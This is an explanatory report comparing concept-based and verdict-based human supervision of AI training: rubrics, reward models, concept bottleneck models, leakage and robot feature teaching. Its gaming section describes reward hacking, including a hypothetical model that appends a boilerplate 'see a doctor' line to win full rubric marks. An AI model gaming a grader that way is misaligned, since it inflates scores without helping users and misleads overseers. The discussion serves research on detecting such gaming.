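# Teaching AI systems concepts or verdicts: two forms of human oversight compared

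## What it means to teach a concept or a verdict

Human oversight of AI training is the use of people's judgments to shape how an AI system behaves. The first and longest round of training teaches a language model to continue text. This does little to make the model favor a correct or safe continuation over a merely likely one, so developers add further rounds in which people, directly or through a stand-in, tell good outputs from bad. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes human judgments as critical at every stage of this process, from curating data to auditing the finished system.

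Concept supervision is human input that names, defines or labels the properties a model should attend to. For example, a physician might write that a good answer states the correct dose. Verdict supervision is human input that judges a whole output without saying which properties decided the judgment, as when the physician reads two answers and picks the better one. This choice is called a pairwise preference, and it is the most common kind of verdict. Unlike writing criteria, picking an answer doesn't require the physician to know in advance what makes an answer good, but the developer then has to work out from the choices what the physician was responding to.

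In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer, so neither kind of input is strictly necessary. Where no such check exists, rubric feedback and preference feedback are the dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares the two approaches in expert work.

### Between the concept and the verdict

Plain labels are the purest form of concept supervision. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, annotators mark photographs of birds for bill shape or wing color, and a classifier learns to predict those marks before it predicts the species. Pairwise preference is the purest form of verdict supervision, and most methods for language models fall between the two.

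A criterion is one separately judged statement about an output, such as "states the correct dose". A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a fixed formula combines into one score. Rubrics come from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort them by how finely they divide quality. Atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no items, analytic rubrics score several dimensions, and holistic rubrics give one overall mark. A holistic rubric is effectively a verdict, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a precursor to true rubrics.

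A principle is a written statement of how a model should behave in many situations. A constitution is a document of principles that developers use to train or grade a model, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes constitutions and rubrics as the same object at different levels of detail, with the constitution setting out what matters before anyone has seen a prompt and a rubric applying it to one prompt or one field.

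| Form | What people supply | Where the weighing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Concept label | Marks for named properties of each example | In a model that developers fit to the final answers |
| Rubric | Criteria and their weights | In the formula, before anyone sees the output |
| Principle | A general statement | In the judge's reading of each case |
| Pairwise preference | A choice between two outputs | In the judge's head, unrecorded |

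Rubrics and principles are hybrids because a list of properties does not rank two outputs. Someone must still decide which answer is better when one is more accurate and the other is easier to follow. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the weights by hand, giving 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall. They also tried giving a language model the whole list, with labels such as "essential", and asking for a single overall rating. This second version did better overall, but the weighing is once again hidden. They describe fixed sums as more controllable but sometimes brittle.

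Principles leave even more open. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, but the list didn't specify how to trade one criterion off against another. Developers could set the weights directly or estimate them from human preferences. Gaebler and colleagues instead had the models they were about to train rank candidate answers, using the constitution as a guide, and fitted weights for 89 of the criteria to those rankings. The concepts therefore came from a document, while the weights came from the models' verdicts.

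Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between judges comes from how they weigh an answer's attributes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between pairs of answers and, separately, to compare the same answers on 87 attributes. For one pair of answers about a home workout, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which was better. Yet all 19 judged the same answer more specific, and all 18 whose judgment stayed the same when the order was reversed judged the other more insightful. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 cases, agreeing 57.6% of the time on the better answer and 92.8% of the time on the attributes. This gap is partly an artifact, because Cao and colleagues chose those cases for the models' disagreement over the better answer. Judges also disagree about some attributes. When two models chose different winners, they agreed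 on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

### From a judgment to a training signal

Training needs a number for every output, and there are far more outputs than people could read. A reward model is one way to get the number. It learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers then train another model on its scores. The steps are these:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
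2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers fit the reward model to many thousands of such picks.
4. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and another 31,000 for the last step, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some later methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

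Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a growing lead moves it toward 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming a judge who perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the sigmoid. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. Only the difference between scores enters the formula,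 so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

A grader supplies the number differently. It is a language model that applies a rubric, rule or principle to an output, or compares two outputs. For a rubric, it reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria and marks each criterion as met or unmet. A formula does the rest. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

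score = (weights of desired criteria that the answer meets + absolute weights of faults that the answer avoids) / (absolute weights of all criteria)

A negative weight marks a fault, and an answer without that fault receives the absolute value of the weight. The score is always between 0 and 1. The rest of the procedure resembles step 4 above. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from the model being trained, had GPT-4o-mini score them, and used the scores to update the model.

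### One medical question, scored twice

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish four-year-old. Answer A gives the correct dose for the child's weight in plain words, but leaves out the warning signs that the child needs a doctor. Answer B lists those signs in technical language and tells the parent to check the package for the dose. Neither recommends aspirin, which doctors generally advise against for feverish children.

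A physician picks A over B. A reward model that has learned from many such picks gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69, so the model predicts that A would win about 69 of 100 such comparisons. During fitting, the model receives a penalty of 0.37 for the physician's choice of A. If the physician had picked B, the penalty would have been 1.17, and fitting would have pulled the two rewards closer together.

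With a rubric, the same two answers come out like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | +5 | met | unmet |
| Lists the warning signs | +3 | unmet | met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | unmet |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | absent | absent |
| Score | | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 | 7/14 = 0.50 |

Answer A earns 5 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, or 0.79. This is not comparable to the earlier 0.69, which is a predicted share of choices, but both methods put A first. The rubric also shows where A lost its three points, whereas a pairwise comparison collapses all the criteria into one, according to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Oddly, a blank reply would score 4/14 under this formula, because it does not recommend aspirin either.

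### Why one verdict fits many reasons

Answers A and B differ in the dose, the warning signs and the plain language, and we cannot tell from the physician's choice which of these mattered. If the physician privately gives them weights d, w and p and adds up the points, A wins whenever d + p is greater than w. The weights 5, 3 and 2 meet that condition, but so do 0, 0 and 1, which would mean the physician cares only about easy reading.

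If the plainly written answers in the data are mostly the ones with correct doses, a reward model can fit the choices well by rewarding plain writing. More comparisons help if they include answers with only one of these properties. Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function best fits a set of preferences. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, one can add the same constant to every score, and fixing the reward of one reference answer removes that option.

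*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that methods that learn from choices alone cannot separate reward from the judge's attention and default leanings without further restrictions. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward between the answers, multiplied by the judge's attention to that difference, plus a default, which is a leaning toward one answer whatever its reward. A 69% preference for A corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. Full attention to a true difference of 0.8, with no default, produces that figure. So does full attention to a difference of −0.4, which would mean that B is the better answer, with a default of 1.2 toward A. Collecting more choices of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the 0.8 but doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking people for their reasons provides a different kind of information.

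Actual ratings raise the same worry. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 chatbot responses. The participants had first reported how much they cared about seven attributes, including factuality and safety. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures that the researchers had designed to capture the seven attributes. This is a correlation, and the text measures may have been poor, since people who prioritized an attribute did favor responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Participants' own written descriptions of what they wanted were more informative, at least about length. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked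 for longer ones gave it more.

Naming the properties first also makes the inference easier. Cao and colleagues held a language model's attribute comparisons fixed and fitted only the 87 weights to outside verdicts. For all four models tested, fitting the weights to 256 verdicts from each data source predicted new verdicts better than fine-tuning the model on the same number. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. A fixed list of concepts seems to help most when verdicts are scarce.

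### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Concept supervision has the opposite weakness, because a rubric can miss errors that its writers didn't foresee. Suppose answer A had also told the parent that any fever in a child causes brain damage. No criterion in the rubric covers that claim, so the score would stay at 11/14. A physician comparing the two answers would probably notice the error at once and choose B.

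*CARMO* (2024) states this mathematically. It proves that for any finite set of criteria, there is some "true reward" that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. However the weights are tuned, a linear prediction of that reward from the criteria is no better than always guessing the average. But the theorem shows only that such a reward exists. People choose criteria they expect to track quality, and although a sensible medical rubric will ordinarily miss some of it, the theorem doesn't establish how often one would miss it altogether.

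Leaving a behavior out of the rubric also matters when developers change the weights. Gaebler and colleagues warn that rewarding a listed behavior more can change unlisted behaviors in uncontrolled ways. They therefore kept criteria for accuracy and clarity in the rubric even though their experiments concerned political lean, sycophancy and the balance between helpfulness and harm.

### Cost, consistency, generalization and gaming

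This report compares the methods on four measures. One is the resources they require, which include people's time and expertise and the computing that graders use. Criteria take thought to write, but developers can reuse them on any number of new answers. Verdicts take less preparation, but Gaebler and colleagues point out that developers generally have to collect new ones when they change what a model should prioritize. Grading can also take a lot of computing. Cao and colleagues needed 182.7 million calls to language models to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers on every attribute.

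Consistency is a matter of agreement, or how often independent judges give the same answer. Raw percentages can mislead here, because two judges who both say "safe" nearly every time will agree a great deal without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two physicians each mark 90 of 100 answers as safe and agree on 84. If they marked answers at random at those rates, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each had marked only half the answers as safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*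 lists several definitions. Under the simplest, both judges toss fair coins, so chance agreement is always 50% and the physicians in the first example would also have a kappa of 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance among any number of judges, even when some answers are missing. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, give an example of how high raw agreement can mislead. They had the language model Command-A judge whether answers to questions about regulated advice and automated decisions were safe, with each answer presented in six languages. Its judgments matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. They recommend reading the two figures together, since alpha can also be low when the judgments are consistent but nearly all the labels are the same.

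Generalization is how well what a model learns carries over to situations unlike its training examples. The usual test is to leave some cases out of training and see how the model handles them. Gaebler and colleagues left out some political topics, changed the reward for political argument, and found that the models' answers shifted on the missing topics too.

Gaming means raising the measured score without improving the quality it is meant to measure; the technical literature calls it reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the imperfect measure goes up while the true objective goes down. It applies this definition to both reward models and rubrics. Nobody can observe the true objective directly, so experiments need a substitute. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer twice, once with the grader used in training and once with a stronger grader from another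 model family. It looks for a high training reward together with a wide gap between the two grades on unfamiliar prompts. The stronger grader can also be wrong. In the paracetamol example, a model might learn to end every answer with "see a doctor if you are worried". A lenient grader could accept that as listing the warning signs and raise answer A from 11/14 to full marks, though the parent would still not know which signs to look for.

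## Labeling concepts for bird and X-ray classifiers

In a concept bottleneck model, the final answer depends only on the predicted concepts. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with a method that suits almost any neural network. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a penalty whenever a unit's output differed from the human label.

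The experiments covered two tasks. In one, the model identifies 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird in a photograph, such as wing color, and uses them to choose among 200 species. In the other, it identifies ten findings in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. Like a verdict, a species name doesn't record which features of the bird led to it, though it is not quite a verdict because nobody is judging an output.

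### Two stages, trained three ways

Call the first stage g and the second stage f. Every training example has an image, a set of concept labels and an answer, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and separately fits f to predict the answer from the human labels. At test time f has to work with g's predictions, which it never met in training.
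- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once, so that g can adjust its version of the concepts to suit the answer.

The joint version minimizes this sum:

loss = error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. A very large λ is roughly equivalent to sequential training, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary model with one layer sized to match the number of concepts. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds, choosing the value that made the model most accurate while it still predicted the concepts well.

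### Who labeled the concepts

The bird labels come from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011). Wah and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to answer 28 questions, taken from an online bird-identification tool, about each of 11,788 photographs. That makes about 330,000 questions, in addition to one species label per photograph. The 28 questions break down into 312 yes-or-no attributes (belly color alone has 15 options). Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels were more prone to error and subjectivity than species labels.

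A single worker who was not a birding expert supplied each attribute label, and Koh and colleagues found that some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. The researchers cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They also dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which cut the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

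After this cleaning, every photograph of a species has the same 112 marks, so the human input amounts to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, most of which a good field guide could supply. The vote removes careless errors, but it also removes real differences between males and females, or adults and young. It also marks a bird's legs as yellow in photographs where a branch hides them.

Radiologists labeled 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. Two of them read the overall grade and the joint space, and a third settled certain disagreements. One reader assessed each of the other findings, but only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean that a radiologist saw none, or that the patient's overall grade was never high enough for anyone to check. In the second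 case, the concept label is partly a copy of the grade the model has to predict. The zeros also made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to tell apart using the concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged those grades.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that labeling m concepts costs m times as much as labeling one, which is why few datasets with concept labels exist. Of the 123 papers on these models that they surveyed, 72 used the bird photographs. They also found noisy concept labels in six of the ten most popular datasets.

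### Accuracy and the traveling birds

The table gives the errors Koh and colleagues measured. The X-ray error is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3, and the bird error is the share of photographs the model misidentified.

| Model | Knee X-rays | Birds | Birds on shifted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
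| Ordinary, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on X-rays and perhaps helped a little. It did lower accuracy on birds, though joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues also trained a model that predicted the concepts as a side task, without forcing its answer to depend on them. This model had the lowest bird error, 16.2%. So the concept labels helped with the bird task, and accuracy fell because the bottleneck made the model rely on them alone.

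With the X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary model trained on all of it. The sequential model needed fewer images but about 2.75 times as many labels, because each image required eleven (ten findings and a grade) instead of one. This makes sense where images are scarce or invasive to obtain and a doctor is looking at each one anyway, which is the case Koh and colleagues had in mind. The bird data showed no comparable reduction in the number of images needed.

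The last column of the table shows the results of a generalization test. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, every species had its own kind of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they shuffled the scenes. An ordinary model can learn to associate sky with robins and then fail on a robin in a field. A concept such as "black wing" applies to many species and so appears against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to it. The bottleneck models were less fragile than ordinary models, but they still weren't robust: they got nearly half the birds wrong, about twice as many as before. Koh and colleagues don't expect the advantage to hold for an arbitrary set of concepts.

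### Correcting a concept at test time

The design's main attraction is that a person can correct the model one concept at a time. If the model predicts a bone spur and the radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image, she changes that one value, and f computes a new grade. With an ordinary model, or a reward model trained on whole-answer preferences, she could reject the final output but could not indicate which part of the reasoning was wrong.

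Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting just two of the ten knee findings lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, so one query covered every wing-color attribute, and a large gain required several queries. The bird result is optimistic, as they acknowledge, because the "true" value they inserted was the majority vote for the correct species. Each correction therefore gave the model some information about the answer that a person looking at an unusual bird might not have had.

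Independent models gained the most from correction because their second stage had learned from human labels. In an early sign of a deeper problem, a joint X-ray model with λ at 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight, got slightly worse when it received the correct concept values.

### Leakage

A concept score is usually a number such as 0.91, not a yes or no. Two birds with black wings could score 0.91 and 0.97 on "black wing", and the second stage could use the difference to tell their species apart. This is called leakage, because the score carries information about the answer that the concept does not contain. A person who reads the score as just "black wing" will misunderstand why the model gave its answer, and one who replaces the score with 1 will erase information the second stage was using.

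Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by shrinking the bottleneck to a single knee finding, which gives only limited information about the grade. For one of the ten findings, a model that received the radiologist's true label had an error of 0.80, while a jointly trained model that had to predict that label from the X-ray had an error of 0.44. The joint model could do better only by passing other information through the same unit. Across all ten findings, the joint models' errors stayed between 0.44 and 0.50, almost regardless of which finding they were supposed to use. The errors of independent and sequential models were much closer to those of models given the true labels. Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each bird concept and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg color"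 on parts other than the leg. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit these models, so the X-ray result is firmer.

Concept models can pass extra information to the second stage even when the concepts are fitted first, rather than jointly with the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and trained a model sequentially with just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both labels were now always "no", so they should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. But the second stage got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The first stage wasn't trained to pass on this information, but its probabilities contained it because they reflect how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four",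 and different digits lie at different distances.

The problem gets worse when a concept is left out. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes when at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they match, but when they differ, yes and no are equally likely. The best possible AUC (the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case) from the true labels is therefore 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999 by encoding the third number in its scores for the other two. Adding an unlabeled unit for the missing concept didn't reliably remove that information from the labeled ones. Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that even rounding every score to yes or no would solve the problem, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can also describe simple data quite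 well.

Later work has tried to put a number on leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use this score for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer))

H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I, the mutual information, is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. If the concept's true label removes 20% of the uncertainty and its predicted score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A companion score measures how much information each concept contains about the other concepts.

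Leakage can fail to show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted almost every concept and answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model lost nothing, but the other ended up 67 percentage points below what its second stage could have achieved if trained on the true values. On the bird data, models with higher leakage scores tended to lose more from such replacements (a correlation of 0.72), and the link was weaker on a set of skin lesions (0.49). Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, but its support comes mainly from synthetic data.

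One popular response to the accuracy problem is to represent each concept with a vector of numbers instead of a single number. This raises accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the richer representation tends to amplify leakage. Parisini and colleagues agree and give a medical example. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes the spread inside "tumor grade", a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

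Leakage resembles gaming because training rewards the model for accurate concepts and accurate answers, and the model can score well on both without using the concepts as the people who labeled them intended. These experiments show that naming a reason and labeling it thousands of times does not by itself make the model depend on it, even though naming the reason is the usual remedy when verdict supervision leaves it out.

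### When the labels are wrong

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that mislabeled concepts can cut performance by 25% in some cases. A correct label can also become wrong during training, because developers routinely crop and shift images, and a crop may remove the feature that the label describes, such as a bird's white belly.

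Their method borrows from techniques that train language models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each image, it draws a set of concepts at random from the model's own predictions and treats the dataset's labels as the better of the two. Training then moves the model toward the dataset's labels only where the two sets differ. Despite the method's name, no person compares anything, so this is still concept supervision. But it assumes only that the labels are better than the model's guesses, not that they are correct.

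If the model gives the dataset's label a probability of p, standard training pushes the model toward that label with a strength of 1 − p, while the new method uses (1 − p)² on average. At p = 0.5, this halves the strength from 0.5 to 0.25. At p = 0.1, where the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, the strength falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. Penaloza and colleagues prove that noise changes their updates less than it changes standard updates. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because halving every standard update would satisfy the same inequality. Most of the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

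The results are encouraging. The bird dataset records how sure each worker was, on a scale from 1 to 4, and Penaloza and colleagues flipped from 10% of the labels that workers were most sure of to 40% of those they were least sure of. A standard concept bottleneck model then identified 73.3% of the birds, and one trained with the new method identified 79.3%. Without the added noise, the figures were 75.3% and 80.0%, so most of the six-point gap was already there. The method may be coping with errors that the dataset and the cropping introduced, or it may just train better. The method also assumes that the species labels are right.

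### Language models as concept labelers

Using a model to do the labeling avoids the cost of human labelers. According to Skirzyński and colleagues, many papers now use language models both to propose the concepts and to label them, but the resulting noise is hard to quantify.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, did quantify it for several vision-language models, which take both images and text. They gave each model the concept lists that people had used and compared its labels with the existing ones. On birds, the best labeler, Grounding DINO, had a precision of 97% (the share of its "yes" marks that were right) and a recall of 90% (the share of true cases that it found). On celebrity faces, the best labeler had 69% precision and 67% recall. On computer-generated shapes, with simple concepts such as "red"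 and "sphere", the highest precision was 32%, from a labeler with 30% recall. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures looked too unlike the models' training data. The reference labels are also imperfect, and those for birds originally came from the same non-expert workers.

Poor concept labels often did little visible harm to the final answers. One bird classifier trained on a model's labels scored 0.68 on species and 0.25 on concepts, while one trained on human labels scored 0.69 and 0.91. On the shapes, a classifier with a concept score of 0.31 still scored 0.96 on the answers. A developer who checked only the answers would see no reason to pay for human labels. Debole and colleagues conclude that the models they used for labeling were not yet an accurate substitute for expert annotation. Those models were small and are now old, and the study left out larger ones because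 of the computing they required. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would label the same pictures.

### From bird attributes to reward models

A reward model can have a concept bottleneck, just as a bird classifier can. Its concepts are properties of an answer, and its final output is a reward. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built such a model with ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One part of the model scores an answer on each concept, another sets the ten weights based on the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum. This works much like a rubric, except that the model learns the weights and can change them for each prompt.

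The labels came from GPT-4o. For pairs of answers in UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, it rated which answer was better on each concept. Ten ratings for every pair would be costly if people had to supply them, so Laguna and colleagues asked which ratings are worth buying. Their best rule was expected information gain, or the amount by which a label should reduce the model's uncertainty:

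gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy here is uncertainty in bits, and the individual predictions come from different plausible versions of the model. Suppose the question is whether answer A is more readable than answer B. If every version gives a probability of 0.5, the average is also 0.5 and the gain is zero, because the pair is ambiguous and one more label won't help much. If half the versions predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and the label will show which half is right.

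Choosing labels this way improved concept accuracy faster than choosing them at random. Picking the concepts with the highest variance did not help much, which fits the example above, since variance alone doesn't separate an ambiguous pair from one that a label would settle. Accuracy at predicting which answer wins was about the same under every rule.

The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that some labels improve the accuracy of a reward model's concept scores more than others, and that this rule finds them. It doesn't show that concept labels make a reward model better at predicting people's choices, because Laguna and colleagues computed the "preferences" as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten concept ratings instead of collecting them from people. A reward model that adds up ten concepts was therefore guaranteed to have the right form. Real preferences might depend on an eleventh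 property, and the biopsy example suggests where that property would go. The researchers also didn't compare their model with an ordinary reward model that has no concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels help, if they help at all.

Even in this favorable setting, better concepts did not produce better preference predictions. The model may have already learned the weighted sum from the preference labels, so more precise estimates of the ten parts added little. Leakage is another possible explanation, because the model trained on concepts and preferences together, whereas some work in robotics teaches the features first. Laguna and colleagues attribute the unsteady preference accuracy to noisy or biased feedback, which here would have to mean noise in GPT-4o's ratings. Cao and colleagues' result with scarce verdicts is better evidence for the value of concepts, because those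 verdicts came from outside sources.

The gain also depended on the language model that turned the text into numbers for the reward model. The main results used Llama 2, which Meta released before UltraFeedback existed. With Llama 3, the numbers already correlated strongly with the ten concepts, and extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen the dataset in training. If it instead learned what "readable" and "coherent" mean from other text, paying for labels of such familiar concepts may be worth less with each new generation of models.

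## Teaching a robot features before preferences

Laguna and colleagues' ten concepts were common English words, so a language model could label them. A robot may need a concept that nobody has defined for it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk. It measures the cup's uprightness and its height above the desk, but nothing about the laptop sitting there. It carries the cup straight over the keyboard, and its owner pushes the arm aside. Robotics researchers call such measurable properties "features" and usually write the reward for a movement as a weighted sum of them, but no weights on uprightness and height can explain the owner's push.

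The robot could request demonstrations of the whole task and fit a reward directly to the raw positions of its joints and the objects. But a demonstration, like a verdict, doesn't show the person's reasons. Someone who steers the cup around the laptop may be protecting the laptop, or may just like curved paths. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) had people first teach the missing feature on its own. Their later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extended the method to robots that start with no features.

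### Showing a robot how close is too close

With the cup and the laptop, the method works like this:

1. The robot compares the owner's push with the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If the real push took far more effort, the owner was probably trying to change something else, and the robot asks for help.
2. The owner places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it outward until the distance feels safe. She repeats this from several heights and in several directions. Each of these movements is a feature trace.
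3. A small neural network learns to turn positions into a feature value that falls along every trace.
4. The robot goes back to the original push and uses it to set the new feature's weight in the reward.

The owner never has to put a number on "close", which people do unreliably. The network learns from order alone, using the Bradley–Terry rule that reward models use for choices:

P(position s has more of the feature than position s′) = sigmoid(φ(s) − φ(s′))

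Here φ is the value of one feature, not the reward. φ should be higher at every earlier position on a trace than at every later one, so a trace of 31 positions supplies 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces supply 4,650. A second term in the loss pushes φ toward one shared value at all the starting points and toward another at all the end points. Without it, the network could order each trace correctly and still put the traces on different scales.

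Bobu and colleagues first tested this with an expert teacher and six features. They compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the network to learn height above the table and distance from the laptop. For a feature that penalized passing between two objects, the network had learned only the general shape after ten traces.

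The traces were also ambiguous, though less so than verdicts. Because a robot's joints move together, a network given all 97 available measurements can fit the traces using the wrong ones. The researchers got better features by training on positions alone or on orientation alone. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was correct about 85% of the time.

### The comparison with demonstrations

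The main experiments gave the robot two features and left out a third, which was distance from the laptop, height above the table or distance from a person. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one of the known ones. It gave no weight to keeping the cup upright, to test whether the robot would learn to ignore it.

The comparison method was a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make the demonstrations likely. Its network also received the two known features. The method had more data because a demonstration contained 61 positions on average and a trace contained fewer than 40.

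Bobu and colleagues measured error as the mean squared difference between the learned reward and the true one. Feature teaching had lower error with every amount of data. Its error also fell as traces were added, while extra demonstrations brought no consistent improvement. The difference between the methods was statistically significant (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). The choice of method explains about 36% of the variation in error that remains after accounting for the task and the amount of data.

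The effect on the robot's behavior was much weaker. The researchers had a planner find the best route under each learned reward for 100 pairs of start and end points, then scored the routes with the true reward. Feature teaching again produced better routes, but the teaching method explained only about 2% of the remaining variation (F(1, 596) = 15.0). Perhaps many routes never go near the places where the worse reward is wrong.

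In the 2022 experiments, the robot started with no features. The expert taught it up to three, one at a time, with up to ten traces each, and then gave one demonstration per feature to show how they combine. The rival method received ten demonstrations per feature. It eventually learned a good reward too when the reward depended only on height above the table, but it did worse than feature teaching with two or three features.

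### When novices taught the features

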